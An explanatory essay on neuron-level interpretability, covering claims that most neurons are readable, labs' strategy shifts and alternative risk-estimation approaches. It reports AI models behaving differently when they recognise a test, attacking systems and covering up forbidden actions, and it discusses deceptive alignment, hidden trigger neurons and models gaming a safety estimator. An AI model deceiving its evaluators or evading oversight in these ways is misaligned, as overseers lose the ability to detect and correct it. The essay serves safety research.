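testingthewaters proposes several kinds of text for a harder test. One is a pattern that the model can learn only from the prompt. A researcher could invent a small world with random rules and hidden states, list some observations from it and ask the model to predict the next. Nothing in the training data would contain those rules, so a description such as "fires on weather reports" would be little help in explaining the answer. The list also includes gibberish, malicious prompts and "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely. Another category is text that developers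 give special emphasis during training, such as system prompts and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether people learn more from it about what the model will do than they would from reading the prompt. Many accurate descriptions might not meet this standard. If the prompt is a contract, readers would already expect a neuron for contracts to be active. The description becomes useful if it helps them predict something they would not otherwise expect, such as the dilution error that Gao and colleagues predicted for long Python lists.

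Goodfire has not replied in the comments under this post or under inneratom-ai's. Its experiments already answer part of the objection, since text written to beat a neuron's record from 10 billion tokens is outside the range of that corpus. But that text is an extreme version of what the neuron already responds to, whereas a jailbreak might use the neuron for something else. Shone and Dunlap offer more relevant evidence, having found that training a model to misbehave reused its neurons' existing functions.

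inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next, in a study that labels neurons independently. Such a study would be most useful if it fixed the cut-off for weak activations and the definition of one job in advance, and reported the results separately for ordinary text and for the harder kinds.

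## Whether a description of every neuron would amount to understanding

If an independent audit confirmed Cammarata's estimate, and someone then described the few neuron poles he could not explain, every neuron in Qwen3-32B would have a description. Researchers disagree about how valuable that would be. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal about ten months before his essay appeared, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change seven weeks afterward.

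### Two laboratories change course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team was disappointed by its own and others' progress on complete reverse engineering. They listed several obstacles. Models seem to store features in superposition, sometimes across layers, and learned dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers ablate one component, others compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Nobody has found a way to build readable frontier models cheaply enough. Modern models also act over many turns, calling tools and reading back their own text, so researchers have far more to explain than a single next-word prediction.

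Readable neurons would remove some of these obstacles. Researchers would not need a learned dictionary, so its error would no longer matter, and superposition would be less of a problem than the team assumed. But components would still compensate for one another, and long tasks would still involve a huge number of activations. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens involves nearly three billion neuron activations. Even with a perfect description of each neuron, someone would still have to find the activations that explain the model's behavior.

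The DeepMind team now starts from a safety problem and tries simple methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector.

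The DeepMind researchers do not rule out complete reverse engineering, but they want to judge it by its results on practical tasks. They had spent much of 2024 lowering the reconstruction error of autoencoders without knowing how low the error had to be or what a given improvement would make possible.

Anthropic's reasons have more to do with urgency. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim was once to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

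People may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers investigating such a case need to know what drove one decision, which is a much narrower question than what every neuron does.

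Some researchers still defend the older goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers points to steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and argues that knowing a model's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what it is doing. One commenter on the DeepMind post objected to choosing research by its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team leaves room for curiosity, but aims to limit open exploration to two weeks and then look for a task that tests the result.

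### Reactions to the essay

Cammarata's essay revived the older goal just as these teams were leaving it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on MIT Technology Review's reporting, quotes an admirer calling it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

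A researcher at Transluce said that neuron descriptions and circuits did not explain complex behaviour. Transluce itself built the automatic describer that Arora and colleagues used to find their "Texas" and "say Austin" neurons.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His estimate may be compatible with the 90% estimate, because "inner workings" could include much more than neurons. Suppose two layers have 1,000 neurons each, and researchers have described 900 in each layer. The first layer could affect the second through a million pairs of neurons. If the researchers know what 100 of those connections do, they have explained 0.01% of the connections, even though they have described 90% of the neurons.

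According to the same summary, Cammarata thinks some people have taken his claims too far, does not consider the findings a full solution, and accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. In the essay, he treats readable neurons as a place to start. Researchers could follow data through the original network and have AI agents test explanations on a large scale, without first training a second model to untangle the network.

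This claim is more modest than the one some readers took from the essay. Africa (2026) summarises it in *David Africa's Shortform* and says the most optimistic version, in which clean neurons are most of what interpretability needs, is highly speculative. In a reply, J Bostock mentions the smaller, more immediate benefit of being able to trace circuits in a network without training transcoders for it.

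Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a good reason to want an outside audit. The critics also have something at stake, since Nanda's team has publicly moved away from the goal that the essay revives and Hilton's organisation is developing a different approach.

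### A processor with every part described

A complete list of parts can leave a system unexplained, as Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, while it ran three video games, and studied it with methods neuroscientists use on brains.

When they disabled the transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong carries out some small operation that this game uses and the others do not, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. The researchers found many patterns of this kind, but these did not reveal how the processor fetches and carries out instructions.

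Describing a transistor is easy, because each one is a switch. By a count of parts, then, anyone can explain 100% of the processor in a sentence. Small circuits already show why this is not enough. A NAND gate, which consists of a few transistors, outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Five of them can add two one-digit binary numbers, a and b:

| a | b | g₁ = NAND(a, b) | g₂ = NAND(a, g₁) | g₃ = NAND(b, g₁) | Sum digit = NAND(g₂, g₃) | Carry = NAND(g₁, g₁) |
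|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All five gates have the same description, and addition doesn't appear in it. The gates add only because of how they are connected.

However, people do understand the 6502. Engineers group its transistors into gates, and the gates into registers and an arithmetic unit, and they could not do this without knowing what a transistor does. A good neuron description is also much more specific than "it is a switch". Someone who knows that a neuron adds "John" has a fair idea of where to look for its causes and effects.

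Research on the modular addition network went through both stages. Researchers first found formulas for most of its neurons, and a later team worked out that the neurons together approximate an integral. Finding the formulas was a large part of the work, but it did not reveal what the neurons compute together. Research on most language-model neurons is still at the first stage, and the chip example suggests that the second could be harder.

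The roundworm *C. elegans* is a weaker comparison, although people often cite it. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Decades later they still could not predict the animal's behaviour from the map. But the map omits the strength of each connection, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and chemical signals that travel by other routes. An artificial network has no such gaps, since all its weights are known and anyone with access to them can run it on any input, so a shortage of measurements does not explain why language models are hard to understand.

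### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Neuroscience also shows how easy it is to find false patterns. Researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond. A scan covers thousands of small regions. If there are 8,000 and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, on average about eight will appear active by chance, so researchers have to correct for the number of tests.

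*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

This could make a large difference to a figure such as 90%. Suppose auditors recognise every neuron that has one main job, but also find one main job for a share b of the neurons that don't have one. If t is the true share, the auditors will report t + (1 − t)b. Setting this to 0.9 gives

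t = (0.9 − b) / (1 − b)

The true share is 89% if b is 10%, 80% if b is 50%, and 50% if b is 80%. Auditors can estimate b with a blind control, such as mixing units from a random network with the real ones.

A random network is an imperfect control, though, because some descriptions of its neurons may be true. Each word has its own vector, so a neuron with random weights will respond to some words more than others, and the description "fires on 'Wednesday'" could be accurate. But the random network has not learned to use that response, so the control works best with tests of how the network uses a neuron's response.

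Some studies of real networks include controls. Shilov and colleagues compared their six "an" neurons with random ones, and Bricken and colleagues compared their features with those from a network with shuffled weights. Both found clear differences, which are hard to dismiss as artifacts of the method. But each comparison covers only particular neurons or features, and a claim about nearly all the neurons in a model needs a comparison that covers nearly all of them.

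### What the unexplained part could hide

The last few per cent of neurons may matter more for safety than all the rest. The "an" group has six of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons. If researchers explained 99% of the model's neurons, the other 1% could still contain more than 700 groups of that size. A group that responds only to a rare trigger would hardly affect average loss or average description quality.

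This is one reason Nanda had become pessimistic before the essay appeared. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, said in summary that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead. *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds* quotes Nanda as saying that full understanding "hasn't really panned out". He did not expect researchers to understand a model well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

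Describing the remaining neurons might not provide a guarantee either. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) considers a plan to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide other aims, by checking each neuron separately, since a single neuron cannot be deceptive. Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says this would fail because deception, like all cognition, depends on how components interact.

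Suppose a model does something dangerous only when three particular neurons are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the neurons activate independently, the dangerous behavior occurs on one input in a million. If the same inputs activate all three, it occurs on one in 100. The risk is 10,000 times higher in the second case, but describing each neuron separately could produce the same three descriptions in both.

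These arguments count against a guarantee, but an incomplete explanation can still reduce risk. The steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and using it required very little understanding of the model. Shone and Dunlap found that training a model to misbehave reused its neurons' existing functions, which gives auditors a starting point. Developers could also use a list of unexplained neurons to flag inputs on which those neurons have an unusually large effect, then have someone examine those inputs. This would not catch a danger that arises from well-understood neurons in an unexpected combination, and it might also miss a group of neurons built to stay hidden.

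### Estimating risk without readable descriptions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is trying to get the guarantee another way. Its researchers want to calculate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic, then train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. People would not need to be able to follow the steps of the calculation.

Winer calls such an estimate "mechanistic" and admits that ARC has no clear definition of the word. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour will resemble observed behaviour. This includes the behaviour of parts of the model, so if two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator may not assume that they do so on others. Most neuron descriptions would break this rule, because researchers write them from samples of activations.

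A single neuron shows what the approach could offer. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights (3, 4) and no bias, and its two inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Their weighted sum then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average activation is

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

This takes one line and no test inputs. Estimating the average by running the neuron on random inputs would take about 85,000 inputs to get the typical error down to 0.01. The difference is greater for rare events. We can also calculate from the bell curve that the activation exceeds 25 about once in 3.5 million inputs, whereas a test on 100,000 inputs has a 97% chance of including no such case.

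Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent. ARC proposes a "matching sampling principle", which holds that for any network design and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights more efficiently than sampling. Many of ARC's methods write the final estimate as a combination of terms for which the estimator has no evidence of correlation. This is meant to address the problem of the three neurons, since it is not enough for each piece to look harmless if the pieces can act together.

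Training, however, creates the kind of structure that an average over random networks ignores. ARC hopes to watch the model during training, detect structure as it forms, and pass it to the estimator as "advice". ARC also needs a way to handle realistic inputs, such as everything people type into ChatGPT, which researchers know only through examples, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour, without which there is no failure rate to estimate.

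If all this worked, nobody would have to decide what counts as one job for a neuron, and developers could act on a rare failure without first seeing it in a test. But a probability of failure would not explain why a model had attacked a particular system, which is what Anthropic's investigators want to know. The estimate also has to stay accurate when developers train a model to lower it, because the model can do so either by becoming safer or by developing structure that the estimator misses.
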